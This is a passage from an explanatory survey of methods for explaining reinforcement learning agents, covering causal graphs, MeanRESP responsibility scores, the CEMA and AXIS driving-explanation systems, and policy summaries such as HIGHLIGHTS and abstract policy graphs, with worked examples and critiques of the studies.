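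The tree gives a more direct answer to "why not barracks?" In one example, the agent has three barracks and builds a depot. The system lowers the number of barracks to 1.99, just past the tree's threshold, and the tree's output changes to building barracks. A fractional number of barracks is impossible in the game, but the result still means that the agent already has enough. Because this counterfactual is about a copy of the policy, it is closer to what the user asked than a calculation about the game.

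The copy may still choose for different reasons, just as the robot that followed the clock and the robot that followed the door left identical logs. The system also removes from its explanation any variable that is not on the action's causal chain. In another example, the tree chooses a depot because the agent has four army units and one barracks. The explanation keeps the units but drops the barracks, because barracks are not on the causal chain from depots to reward, even though the tree checked the number of barracks before choosing. Dropping the barracks gives a simpler account of what the depot is for, but hides part of why the tree chose it.

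The model's other addition, which gives it its name, is the *distal action*, the later action that depends most on the present one. In the 240 explanations that the researchers had collected, people often mentioned a future action that the current one made possible. Psychologists call this pattern an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C. For instance, a storm leaves water on the road, the water turns to ice, and the next day somebody slips. A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, predicts the distal action from the preceding states and actions, and the system includes it in an explanation only if it belongs to the current action's causal chain.

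The researchers compare the two kinds of explanation for an agent that trains a marine, a basic soldier, instead of building barracks. The older model's explanation is that this gives the agent more units, which serves the goal of destroying the enemy. The distal explanation adds that the army is below its optimal size of 18 and that training a marine will enable an attack, which is the step between having more units and destroying the enemy. The graphs are still drawn by hand, which the researchers acknowledge may become infeasible in larger environments.

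### Learning the graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) removes the need for a hand-drawn graph. Its system uses a conditional independence test to decide where the arrows go. It draws an arrow from a current state or action variable to a next-state variable if the first still helps predict the second once all the other current variables are known. Every arrow points forward in time, which settles its direction. Timing could not settle the direction in the corridor experiment, because the red and blue agents moved at the same moment.

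The result is one graph for all actions, but an action influence model must specify which arrows matter under each action. Learning a separate graph for each action would split the data into small pieces, and would be impossible for an action like setting a throttle, which can take infinitely many values. Yu and colleagues instead train a neural network to weight each current variable according to the action, and they discard arrows whose weight falls below a threshold. In an environment they designed to contain misleading correlations, this method recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies, compared with 90.0% for the weights alone. In StarCraft II, using the weights alone led to explanations such as the claim that the number of supply depots naturally grows with time.

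To explain an action, the system simulates the next few steps with its model and the agent's policy, then traces every path from the current state to the rewards that the user cares about. It can do the same for an action the agent didn't take. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent with 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible. The agent builds supply depots because it needs one before it can build barracks, which produce marines, and because the number of depots limits the number of marines.

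The learned graph also has no arrow from workers to money, because the agent had rarely tried building more workers. This is wrong about the game, where workers collect minerals and having more of them brings in more money. But Yu and colleagues used the same model to generate simulated experience, from which the agent learned its policy. An agent that practises in a simulation where extra workers bring in no extra money has little reason to build them, so the error may be part of the correct explanation of its behaviour.

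This is the best reply so far to the objection that these models describe only the environment. But although the model shaped what the agent learned, the agent's policy is still a separate neural network that may have picked up shortcuts of its own. The reply also does not apply when the model is fitted to a policy that has already been trained, as in Yu and colleagues' lunar lander example, which used 150,000 samples from such a policy. People also still have to choose the variables. Yu and colleagues reduced the hundreds provided by the game's interface to six.

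Learning a causal graph of the environment is not enough to explain what an agent does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists other systems that learn sparse causal graphs, including Sergei Volodin's CauseOccam. Yu and colleagues say CauseOccam helps people understand the environment but gives no insight into the agent's behaviour.

### Reasons that build up over time

Some behaviour has causes spread over many steps. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) extends an earlier method called structural causal explanation, which it illustrates with a man named Hans. A user asks why Hans's mobility is below average. For each direct cause of mobility, the system checks whether Hans's value pushes his mobility in the direction observed. If it does, the explanation uses "because", and if not, "although". The system then does the same for the causes of those causes.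 The resulting explanation is that Hans's mobility is poor because of his poor health, which is mostly due to his high age, although his nutrition is good.

The new version adds arrows from earlier times to later ones, so that last year's health can affect this year's. It collects the reasons in a tree and can follow the arrows backwards to causes or forwards to effects. When the same reason holds for several years in a row, it merges the repeats into one statement. The method compares values with a population average. It can explain why a value is unusually low, but it has no separate step for explaining why an agent took one action rather than another.

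Dhami and Kersting also apply it to an agent in a simple game with coins, an enemy and a power-up that makes the enemy safe to attack. The agent, which they call the Killer, is programmed to get the power-up, attack the enemy and then head for the goal. They recorded 500 games and learned separate graphs for three situations, defined by whether the power-up and the enemy were still there. Because "targeting the enemy" is a variable in these graphs, the graphs describe the agent's behaviour as well as the game.

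The results are hard to interpret causally. In one forward-looking explanation, targeting the enemy has a positive effect on colliding with it but a negative effect on killing it in the next step, plausibly because an agent still approaching the enemy is usually not about to kill it. One of the learning methods, Granger causality, tests only whether past values of one variable help predict another. Dhami and Kersting say that they assume the graphs to be causal "for the moment".

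### Successors in 2026

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue that attaching actions to arrows is a mistake in games with many units. Attacking units can do little except attack, so there will always be an arrow from them to the enemy's base when they are destroying it, and the user learns little from it that watching the game would not show. Conditional independence tests also become very slow as the number of variables grows.

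Zhang and colleagues' system works with features chosen by experts, such as the number of barracks or of each type of soldier. For each pair of features, it trains a model to predict the change in the second from the first and all the other features. It then compares the predictions for a high and an ordinary value of the first feature, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if almost all the estimated effects have the same sign. The arrow shows a causal effect only if the features include everything that influences both features in the pair. Zhang and colleagues include elapsed time because things that tend to happen at the same stage of a game would otherwise look connected.

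In one position from the game MicroRTS, the graph shows that barracks lead to more ranged soldiers, which lead to fewer enemy heavy soldiers. A user can see a strategy in this and ask what would happen if the agent had more heavy soldiers of its own. But Zhang and colleagues say that an arrow may combine the effects of many simultaneous actions by both sides and so correspond to no single action. The system handles larger battles by giving up the direct comparison between two actions. Zhang and colleagues also say that their graphs are stand-ins for the agent's behaviour and do not recover its "internal reasoning".

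*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes another method, by Kekić and colleagues, that compresses a whole reinforcement learning system into a small causal model. This method sets a stricter standard, because the small model must respond to interventions in the same way as the original system. A model that only fitted the agent's past behaviour would not meet that standard.

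The comparison can also include the agent's own policy. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), the user names the action they expected, and the system generates an earlier state in which the agent would have chosen it. The user can then compare that state with the real one. For the StarCraft player, the generated state might have three depots already built, and the number 3 would then come from what the agent does rather than from what is optimal according to a graph.

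## How can causes be found by changing what the agent's decision depends on?

A generated state in which the agent would have built barracks may differ from the real state in several ways. To find out which differences mattered, an analyst can change one thing at a time and check whether the action changes. The analyst can also change the rewards and probabilities a planner used to calculate its policy, or remove one of the other cars from a simulated road and run the scene again.

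### A causal graph of the agent's own calculation

Madumal and colleagues' model describes the game, whereas Nashed and colleagues draw a causal graph of the calculation that produces the agent's action. Their method mainly suits planners, which compute a policy from an explicit Markov decision process.

They use two graphs. In the first, state factors such as a robot's position and battery level determine the state, and the state determines the action. The policy stays fixed, so this graph can only show what the agent would have done in a different state. The second graph includes the inputs used to compute the policy. Rewards and transition probabilities determine the value of each state, V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), and the values determine the action. To test whether a reward is a cause, the system changes it and recomputes the policy. The discount factor γ also affects the result, but it belongs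 to the context, the variables that the analyst has decided never to cite as causes. The longer journal version, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025), compares this omission to leaving oxygen out of the explanation of a house fire.

Influence in the second graph runs backwards in time, from states the agent may reach later to the choice it makes now, because the value of an action depends on the values of the states it leads to. If the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, the graph has no loops and the analysis is exact, apart from rounding continuous quantities to discrete values. If the agent plans indefinitely and can return to earlier states, the graph has loops because the values depend on each other. In that case, the analysis covers only a limited number of steps ahead and removes any arrow that does not lead from a more distant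 state to a nearer one, so the result is approximate.

### Weak causes and actual causes

Nashed and colleagues use an older version of Halpern and Pearl's definition than the one Halpern and Pass give. For an event φ, such as "the robot turns left", X = x is a *weak cause* if three conditions hold:

- X = x and φ are both true in the case at hand.
- There is another value x′ of X, and a set W of other variables with values w, such that φ is false when X = x′ and W = w.
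- φ remains true when X = x, even if some or all of the variables in W take their values from w.

An *actual cause* is a weak cause with no idle parts.

Halpern and Pass only allow the analyst to hold other variables at their actual values, whereas here W can take values it never had. The third condition limits this freedom by excluding changes to W that would alter the action without any change in X.

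Suppose that the delivery robot turns left at the junction if the door on the right is closed or if its battery is low, since the charger is on the left. Today both are true. Opening the door would make no difference, because the low battery would still send the robot left. But if the battery were full, the robot would turn left with the door closed and right with it open. Under the older definition, the closed door is therefore an actual cause, and so is the low battery. Under Halpern and Pass's version, only the two together are a cause, because the analyst cannot pretend that the battery is full. Either answer would be reasonable for a user who asks why the robot turned left, but "the door was closed" by itself would wrongly suggest that opening it would have changed the turn.

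### Scoring a cause by hand

An agent may have many causes for one action, so Nashed and colleagues rank them with an algorithm called MeanRESP. It first changes only the factor under test. If that never alters the action, it lets one other factor vary as well, then two, and so on. It stops at the first positive score, which it calculates as

ρ = σ / (t × (1 + β)).

Here β is the number of other factors that vary, and the algorithm tries t settings of those factors. For each setting that meets the third condition, the algorithm increases σ by the share of the tested factor's possible values that change the action.

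The robot's policy at the junction is small enough to do this by hand.

| Door | Battery | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Low | Left (what happened) |
| Open | Low | Left |
| Closed | Full | Left |
| Open | Full | Right |

To score the closed door, start with β = 0. Opening the door while the battery stays low leaves the action at "left", so the score is zero and the algorithm continues. With β = 1 the battery can vary, and it has two settings, so t = 2. If it is low, opening the door again changes nothing. If it is full, the robot still turns left with the door closed, so the third condition holds, and it turns right with the door open. One of the door's two values changes the action, which adds 1/2 to σ. The result is

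ρ = (1/2) / (2 × 2) = 1/8.

The low battery also scores 1/8. If the battery had been full all along, the closed door would have scored 1/2, the highest possible score for a factor with two values. The pair of door and battery scores 1/4, because one of its four combinations gives "right". But the pair is not an actual cause under this definition, because each member is already a weak cause.

The score depends on details that have little to do with the door. If the state also records whether it is evening, and the policy ignores this, the algorithm has four settings to try instead of two, and the door's score falls to 1/16. A factor with more possible values can also score higher, up to 5/6 if it has six.

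Other definitions give the door different scores. The RESP score for classifiers, on which MeanRESP builds, considers the best change to the other factors (*Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Keeping only the better battery setting would likewise give the door 1/4. The plain responsibility score in the 2025 article is 1/(1 + |W|), where |W| is the number of other variables changed, and gives the door 1/2. The choice of definition can matter a great deal when several agents share responsibility for an outcome. In simulations in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), correcting for undesirable properties of common definitions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the attribution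 method.

### A robot that repairs itself

Nashed and colleagues tried their method on a simulated robot that moves around a grid and can head for any of four goals. It has access to its position, the time left until it breaks down, and whether its location is normal, good for repairs or hazardous. The penalty is 10 for breaking down beyond repair or entering a hazardous square, and 1 for most other steps. At a fork, the robot can go left or right, but where it ends up is partly random.

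| Scenario | Where the system looks for causes | Action | Causes found, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State factors | Repair | Repair location (0.64) |
| 2 | State factors | Up | Normal location (0.50), position (0.26) |
| 3 | State factors | Left | Position (0.60), normal location |
| 4 | State factors | Left | Time to failure (0.85), position (0.68), normal location (0.60) |
| 5 | Rewards | Left | Goal 3 (0.55), goal 1 (0.30) |
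| 6 | Rewards, with repairs earning 2 | Left | Goal 3 (0.55) |
| 7 | Transition probabilities, with equal rewards on the left | Left | Odds on the right (0.66) |
| 8 | Transition probabilities | Left | Odds on the right (0.66), odds on the left (0.56) |
| 9 | Future values | Left | Paths to goal 1 |

The scores for state factors are best read as a ranking, because the published algorithm could not have produced all of them. Location type has three possible values, so any score for it above 1/3 should be exactly 2/3.

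The causes make sense. In scenario 4, the robot has two steps left before it fails and would break down on the way to goal 2, so time to failure comes first.

Simple arithmetic for scenario 5 is consistent with the finding that only goals 1 and 3 are causes. Going left leads to goal 2, worth −50, with probability 0.6 and otherwise to goal 1, worth 80. Ignoring discounting and the cost of each step, the expected reward is 2. Going right leads to goal 3, worth −40, with probability 0.99, and we assume it otherwise leads to goal 4, worth 100. The expected reward is then −38.6, so the robot goes left. A low enough reward for goal 1, or a high enough one for goal 3, would make it go right. Lowering goal 2 to −100, the minimum the experiment allows, would reduce the expected reward of going left to −28, which is still better than going right. Goal 4 already has the maximum reward of 100, so it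 can't be raised to make the robot go right.

In scenario 6, the reward is badly specified. The robot is in the same state and takes the same action, but each repair now gives a reward of 2 instead of −1. The robot goes left to repair itself repeatedly at the same spot, and never visits goal 1. Changing the reward for goal 1 no longer affects its choice, so goal 1 disappears from the list of causes. Someone who knows the robot should be heading for goal 1 would notice that something is wrong.

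However, the list does not include the faulty reward, and changing that reward alone would not have added it, because the robot also goes left when repairs cost 1 (Scenario 5). The repair reward and goal 1 are each enough to send the robot left, like the low battery and the closed door, so the analyst has to vary both to find either. If the system had done this, both would have met the definition of a weak cause. Because it did not, the user has to infer the fault from what is missing from the list.

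The last three scenarios concern chance and the future. The odds of reaching one goal or the other do not matter in scenario 7, where both goals on the left are worth 80, but they do in scenario 8, where one is worth 80 and the other −50. In scenario 9, the system finds that paths to goal 1 contribute most to the value of going left, which an explanation based on the most likely outcome would leave out because the robot is more likely to reach goal 2.

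The event in each of the nine scenarios is that the robot took the action it did. None has a foil, so the scenarios do not test the contrastive questions that the method allows. Nashed and colleagues tested people's reactions in another setting, simulated driving, where 189 participants ranked the explanations.

The state-factor results also involve some situations that could never occur. On a fixed map, the robot's position determines its type of location, but the method treats the two as separate. It identifies the normal location as a cause in scenario 2 by computing what the robot would do if the same square were good for repairs. A planner may have already computed an action for that state. A neural network will also output an action, but if its training included nothing similar, that action may be poor evidence of how it makes decisions in practice.

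Neural networks also limit the method. Nashed and colleagues extended MeanRESP to them in 2025, but a trained network does not explicitly represent the rewards, probabilities and values behind its policy. An analyst with access only to the network can therefore test its inputs but cannot repeat the analysis that revealed the repair problem. The most widely used alternative for such networks is the Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over different combinations of the other inputs. It scores each input separately, whereas MeanRESP can also score sets of inputs that matter together. However, the number of sets to check grows exponentially with the number of factors, although sampling can reduce the work.

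### Sampling futures around a driving decision

In traffic, the causes of a car's action often include what other drivers are doing, and a causal graph of all of them would soon become unmanageable. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a system that needs no causal graph, only a model that can simulate how the scene might continue from a given moment.

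CEMA is based on Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory of how people choose causes. The theory is that people imagine alternatives close to what really happened and pick the factor that correlates most strongly with the outcome across those alternatives. For example, if a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the drinking because, on similar roads in similar weather, drivers crash when drunk but not when sober.

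To explain an action, CEMA rewinds the scene to a point before the action began and simulates 100 possible continuations. For each one, it records the agent's rewards, what every vehicle did, and whether the agent took the action. It uses these records to produce two kinds of explanation.

**Mechanistic** explanations cite the behaviour of other vehicles. CEMA describes each vehicle with yes-or-no features, such as whether it decelerates or is slower than the agent's car. It then fits a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the probability of the action from the features, and ranks the features by their weights. It does this separately for the periods before and after the action starts.

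**Teleological** explanations cite the agent's goals. CEMA subtracts the average rewards in simulations without the action from those in simulations with it. The rewards cover time to the destination, collisions, acceleration and whether the car arrives. If the car took 12 seconds on average when it changed lanes and 17 when it did not, the explanation would be that changing lanes saves time.

For goals, CEMA rewinds to just before the action, because the rewards depend only on what the agent does from then on. For mechanisms, it rewinds one action further, so that the other vehicles' earlier behaviour can vary too.

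In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down to turn right, and the car changes lanes. If a passenger asks why, CEMA's answer is that changing lanes will shorten the time to the goal. If the passenger asks why it is quicker, CEMA's answer is that the other vehicle is slower, and then that it is about to slow down and turn. Separating the earlier and later periods helps because the other vehicle was at first faster than the self-driving car and later slower, and an average over the whole scene could cancel out these differences.

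In all four test scenarios, the causes CEMA found agreed with explanations that experts had written. It still found the original causes in a version of the lane-change scene with 20 vehicles and 180 features. The causes also changed little when Gyevnar and colleagues ran far fewer simulations or made the predictions of other drivers' behaviour increasingly random. The result with random predictions is good evidence that CEMA can cope with vague predictions. A model that assigns high probability to wrong predictions, for instance that drivers never give way, would be a harder test.

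The ranked factors are less clearly causes in CEMA than in MeanRESP, because CEMA looks for correlations in its simulations. For behaviour before the action, the correlations are fairly good evidence of causation, because the simulator picks the other vehicles' goals and routes at random, much as in an experiment. Once the action has begun, cause and effect are harder to separate. For example, a car that moves into a clear lane can speed up, which makes the vehicle it left behind "slower than us". That feature will then correlate with the lane change partly because the lane change caused it.

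The goal-based comparison could understate the time saved by changing lanes, because the car may change lanes mostly in simulations where the vehicle ahead slows down, and those journeys would be slow anyway. Gyevnar and colleagues follow the method of randomised trials, which assign treatment at random, but in their simulations a planner determines when the car changes lanes. Forcing the car to change lanes in a random half of the simulations would remove this bias.

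CEMA can answer contrastive questions by comparing simulations that contain the fact with those that contain the foil. In the experiments, though, people wrote each question by hand in a structured format, and a rule-based text generator produced the answers. In their user study, Gyevnar and colleagues compared these answers with explanations written by people.

### Letting a language model choose the experiments

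AXIS, the system in which Gyevnár and colleagues combine simulation with a language model, comes from largely the same team. CEMA samples many futures and looks for patterns, whereas in AXIS a language model chooses one experiment at a time. It has four commands:

- *add* puts a new vehicle with a given start and destination into the scene.
- *remove* takes a vehicle out from the start.
- *whatif* makes a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre at a chosen time.
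- *what* looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

The language model first receives the user's question and a text description of the scene. It issues a command, the simulator runs it, and AXIS turns the outcome into text, including the effect on the agent's rewards. The model then drafts an explanation and chooses its next command. This repeats until the model signals that it is done, or for at most ten rounds, and then the model writes a final answer.

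The main example is again a car that changes lanes when another vehicle cuts in. In the run that Gyevnár and colleagues show, the language model first checks what two nearby vehicles were doing. It then makes the car stay in its lane, and safety and efficiency get worse. Finally, it removes the vehicle that cut in, and the car no longer changes lanes. Removing the vehicle is a but-for test that involves the car's own policy, because the car can still react to the emptier road. Forcing the car to stay in its lane overrides the policy, so it shows only what the foil would have led to, as the action influence model does.

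Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Traffic was normal in five scenarios, another driver behaved irrationally in two, and some vehicles were hidden from view in three. For comparison, the same models also explained each scenario without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, replaced human judges. It rated how well each explanation matched an expert's, and used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. The arrows below run from the language model alone to the same model with AXIS.

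| Language model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, the judge predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time. Explanations written without the simulator therefore mostly didn't help the judge predict the goal, while those from AXIS helped for four of the five models. Predictions of the next action improved for two models and got worse for three, and ratings for satisfaction, trust and completeness were also mixed.

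The gains in correctness are less certain than they look. They range from 0.23 to 0.64 points, while the margins of error on the individual scores are mostly around 0.3. The comparison also favours AXIS, because it produces a draft in every round and the published figures use the one that the same judge rated best for preference and correctness. A language model without a simulator would probably also have scored higher if it had several attempts and only the best one counted. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that the judge was biased and that a study with people is still needed. The judge tended to mark explanations down for omitting exact times and distances, which human passengers may not want.

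AXIS did worst where another driver behaved irrationally or some vehicles were out of sight. The language models seemed to treat all drivers as following the rules of the road, so they never tried making a vehicle act irrationally. When told there might be hidden vehicles, they either failed to find the relevant one or treated every other vehicle as hidden. All five models date from April 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. CEMA samples from everything possible under its model, with some extra weight on unlikely behaviour, so it does not depend on anyone proposing the right experiment.

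### What each method needs

| Method | What the analyst must have | What it can cite |
|---|---|---|
| MeanRESP on state factors | A policy that gives an action for any state, and the possible values of each factor | Parts of the current state |
| MeanRESP on rewards, probabilities and values | The whole decision process, and time to solve it again | What the agent expects and is rewarded for |
| CEMA | A model that simulates all the agents, plus suitable features | Other agents' behaviour, the agent's rewards |
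| AXIS | A simulator that can override the agents, plus a capable language model | Anything that the simulator reports in words |

The method in the first row requires the least information, since the analyst doesn't need to look inside the policy or know what will happen next. But it can only find causes in the state. It may correctly identify the low battery as a cause of the robot's turn, but it cannot show that the robot wanted to reach the charger.

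With a simulator, explanations can cite events and outcomes. According to an earlier account of AXIS by Gyevnár and colleagues, the simulator only has to let the analyst override an agent's actions and then continue from a given state, as most environments for training several agents already do. Language models with up to 7 billion parameters were not good enough to choose the experiments, because they copied text from the description they were given instead of proposing useful ones.

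The more a method relies on simulation, the more its explanations depend on the simulated agents behaving like the real ones. The researchers in the driving experiments could easily ensure this because they had the planner that controlled the car. A crash investigator may have only recordings and could train a simulator on them, but if the simulated car brakes for a different reason from the real one, removing a vehicle from the simulation will lead the investigator to the wrong cause.

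## How is an agent's overall behaviour described without a causal model?

The methods in the driving experiments start with an action that somebody has asked about. A building manager deciding whether to let the delivery robot work unsupervised may not have a question yet, because she hasn't seen enough of the robot to notice anything odd. She could watch recordings, but most would show it driving along empty corridors. A *policy summary* gives her a short selection or abstraction of the agent's behaviour instead. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) calls this approach a "non-causal description of the agent's global behavior". Some summaries are clips of the agent in action, and others merge similar situations into a graph small enough to read.

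### Picking the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, presented a method for choosing clips that several later studies have built on. Their algorithm runs the agent in simulation and gives each state s an importance,

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

which is the gap between the values of the best and worst actions available there. If every action leads to about the same return, it hardly matters what the agent does, and the state scores close to zero.

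The user sets the number of clips in the summary. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the least important one already there only if the new state is more important. Each clip includes the moves before and after the important state, because a single frame means little without context. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulated games. After choosing a state, the algorithm skipped the next 50 states so that clips would not overlap.

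Suppose the budget is two clips, and the delivery robot meets the five situations below in order, far enough apart that their clips would not overlap. The values are invented, and the robot receives a penalty of 20 for driving down the stairs.

| Situation | Best action | Second best | Worst | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wide corridor | Keep right, 7.3 | Keep left, 7.2 | Wait, 6.6 | 0.7 |
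| 2. Beside the locker, battery low | Charge, 8.1 | Use the locker, 4.0 | Drive to the office, 0.0 | 8.1 |
| 3. Top of the stairs | Turn away, 7.3 | Wait, 6.6 | Drive on, −20.0 | 27.3 |
| 4. Top of the stairs again | Turn away, 6.6 | Wait, 5.9 | Drive on, −20.0 | 26.6 |
| 5. Office door | Hand over the parcel, 10.0 | Wait, 9.0 | Drive away, 8.1 | 1.9 |

Clips of the corridor and the locker fill the summary. A clip of the stairs then replaces the corridor clip, and a clip of the second visit to the stairs replaces the locker clip. The office door scores too low to be included, so the manager gets two clips of the robot turning away from the same stairs.

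Amir and Amir's second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids this by comparing each new state only with the most similar state in the summary. Suppose the first visit to the stairs most resembles the corridor, which it replaces. The second visit most resembles the first, which has a higher score, so the second is left out. The office door most resembles the locker, another place to leave a parcel, and is left out because it scores 1.9 to the locker's 8.1. The manager now sees one clip of the stairs and one of the robot going off to charge when a locker is right beside it.

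The stairs get the highest score only because the robot could drive down them, which no competent robot would consider. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense where an agent has many actions and would never consider the worst. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the second-best value instead of the worst for its Pac-Man agents. On that measure, the locker scores 4.1, the office door 1.0 and the stairs 0.7. Which measure is better depends on the user, and a manager worried about accidents would probably still want to see the stairs.

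### Can people pick the better agent?

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and these averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus of 10 cents whenever they chose the better agent.

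In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries made of HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips from random moments, or clips from the start of the agent's play. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the opening clips. If 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, for example, odds 2.4 times as high would mean about 78% did with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on.

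The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the choice between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. But in a second experiment with 48 people, it held across all three pairs, with odds about three times as high. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did even better on the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents. Participants often explained their choice by saying that a ghost caught the weaker agent in one clip.

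People's confidence did not reliably reflect whether they were right. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

Choosing the better player is also easier than knowing where a player will fail. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that the largest value gaps identify the agent's best performance, and adds other criteria to show its limitations. A more serious problem is that the importance scores come from the agent's own values. If the delivery robot has never learned that stairs are dangerous, it will assign similar values to driving on and turning away. The top of the stairs will then score close to zero, and the summary will leave out the clip that the manager most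 needs to see. Amir and Amir recognise that weak agents may not identify the states people care about, and propose combining the scores of several agents.

### Letting a language model describe the clips

Even well-chosen clips leave viewers to work out the agent's strategy for themselves. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this. A rule-based program first turns each observation and action into text, such as a note that the agent faces a locked door and moves forward. The language model then summarises the text from many episodes. If the text is too long to read at once, the model summarises the parts separately and then summarises the summaries. It writes several versions of the final summary, and the system picks one that is neither the closest to their average meaning nor the furthest from it.

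In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and people identified agents from the text at least as well as from the clips. The identification result is better evidence than the preference, because people might also prefer a fluent summary that was wrong. Admoni and colleagues acknowledge this risk and also compared the summaries with ones written by experts. The method still depends on the program that writes the captions. If the captions never mention the battery, the language model cannot detect that the robot charges when the battery is low.

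### Merging states into a graph

A graph can cover everything in the agent's log by treating many states as one, whereas clips cover only a handful of states. Topin and Veloso (2019) introduced the Abstract Policy Graph in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Each node represents a group of states that the agent treats alike and is labelled with the agent's action there. Each arrow is labelled with the probability of moving from one group to another.

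Their algorithm needs the policy, the agent's value function V, and a log of transitions (a state, the action taken, and the next state). It describes states by yes-or-no features. It discards any transition in which the present policy would have acted differently, and sorts the rest by action. Within each action's group, it then scores every feature f:

I_f = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ × p₁).

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values V of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are those states' shares of the group. The algorithm finds the feature with the largest absolute score across all groups and splits that group into states with and without the feature. It repeats this until no score exceeds a threshold.

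In Topin and Veloso's example, an agent in a workshop has to make item 1. Item 1 requires items 3 and 4, item 3 requires item 4, and making an item uses up its parts. The agent can also make item 2, which isn't needed for item 1. Every step carries a penalty of 1 except the one that produces item 1. The best policy is as follows.

| Items the agent has, apart from item 2 | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
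| None | Make item 4 | −3 |
| Item 4 | Make item 3 | −2 |
| Item 3 | Make item 4 | −1 |
| Items 3 and 4 | Make item 1 | 0 |

Each row covers two states, one with item 2 and one without, so there are eight states. Sorting by action groups the first and third rows together, since the agent makes item 4 in both. Within that group, the average value is −3 without item 3 and −1 with it. If the two cases are equally common, the score for item 3 is (−3 + 1) × √(0.5 × 0.5) = −1. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm splits the group, which gives four nodes, one per row. Item 2 always scores zero, so it never causes a split.

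The algorithm labels the arrows by counting logged transitions. If 100 transitions start in one group and 80 of them end in another, the arrow from the first to the second gets a probability of 0.8. Nothing in the workshop is random, so the four nodes form a single chain in which each arrow has probability 1.

The graph depends heavily on the threshold. Topin and Veloso used a threshold of 1 in their experiments on workshops of this kind, which would leave the group for making item 4 whole in this example. Its node would have arrows to making item 3 and making item 1, each with probability 0.5. A reader might conclude that an agent with nothing in stock sometimes makes item 4 and goes straight on to item 1, which is impossible. This error arises because the graph's probabilities are based only on the current group, but the next group also depends on which state within the current group the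 agent is in.

In larger, randomly generated workshops with 15 items, the method was right more than 93% of the time about whether a feature mattered, even when the log covered only a tenth of the states. Its predictions of later actions were consistently correct in workshops without chance events, but with chance events they became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went. The graphs stayed small even for workshops with over a billion states, but Topin and Veloso had not finished testing whether people could use them.

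The nodes have identifiers such as b₁₆ instead of descriptions, which makes the graph harder for users to understand. In *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022), the user supplies simple statements about the task, such as "there is a stop sign", and the system labels each node with a combination of them. *CAPS* also forms the groups differently, using fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour. It scatters artificial data points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two apart, so that regions crowded with real points become groups. Cutting the tree nearer the root gives fewer, broader groups. The system chooses where to cut by adding up penalties for inaccurate estimates of the groups' values, for mixing different actions in one group, and for having many nodes.

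People who saw CAPS graphs identified the agent's state and next action correctly 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. A gap this large probably has a lot to do with the labels on the nodes. McCalmon and colleagues point out that nobody can interpret Topin and Veloso's graph beyond its shape, since its nodes have no descriptions. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people need words on the nodes, but weaker evidence about which way of grouping states is better.

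### Summaries of a team

With several agents, a graph quickly becomes too large to read. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) describes three rescue robots, one flying and two on the ground. Even with each robot's state reduced to six yes-or-no features, such as whether it has detected the victim, the graph had 63 joint states and 577 transitions.

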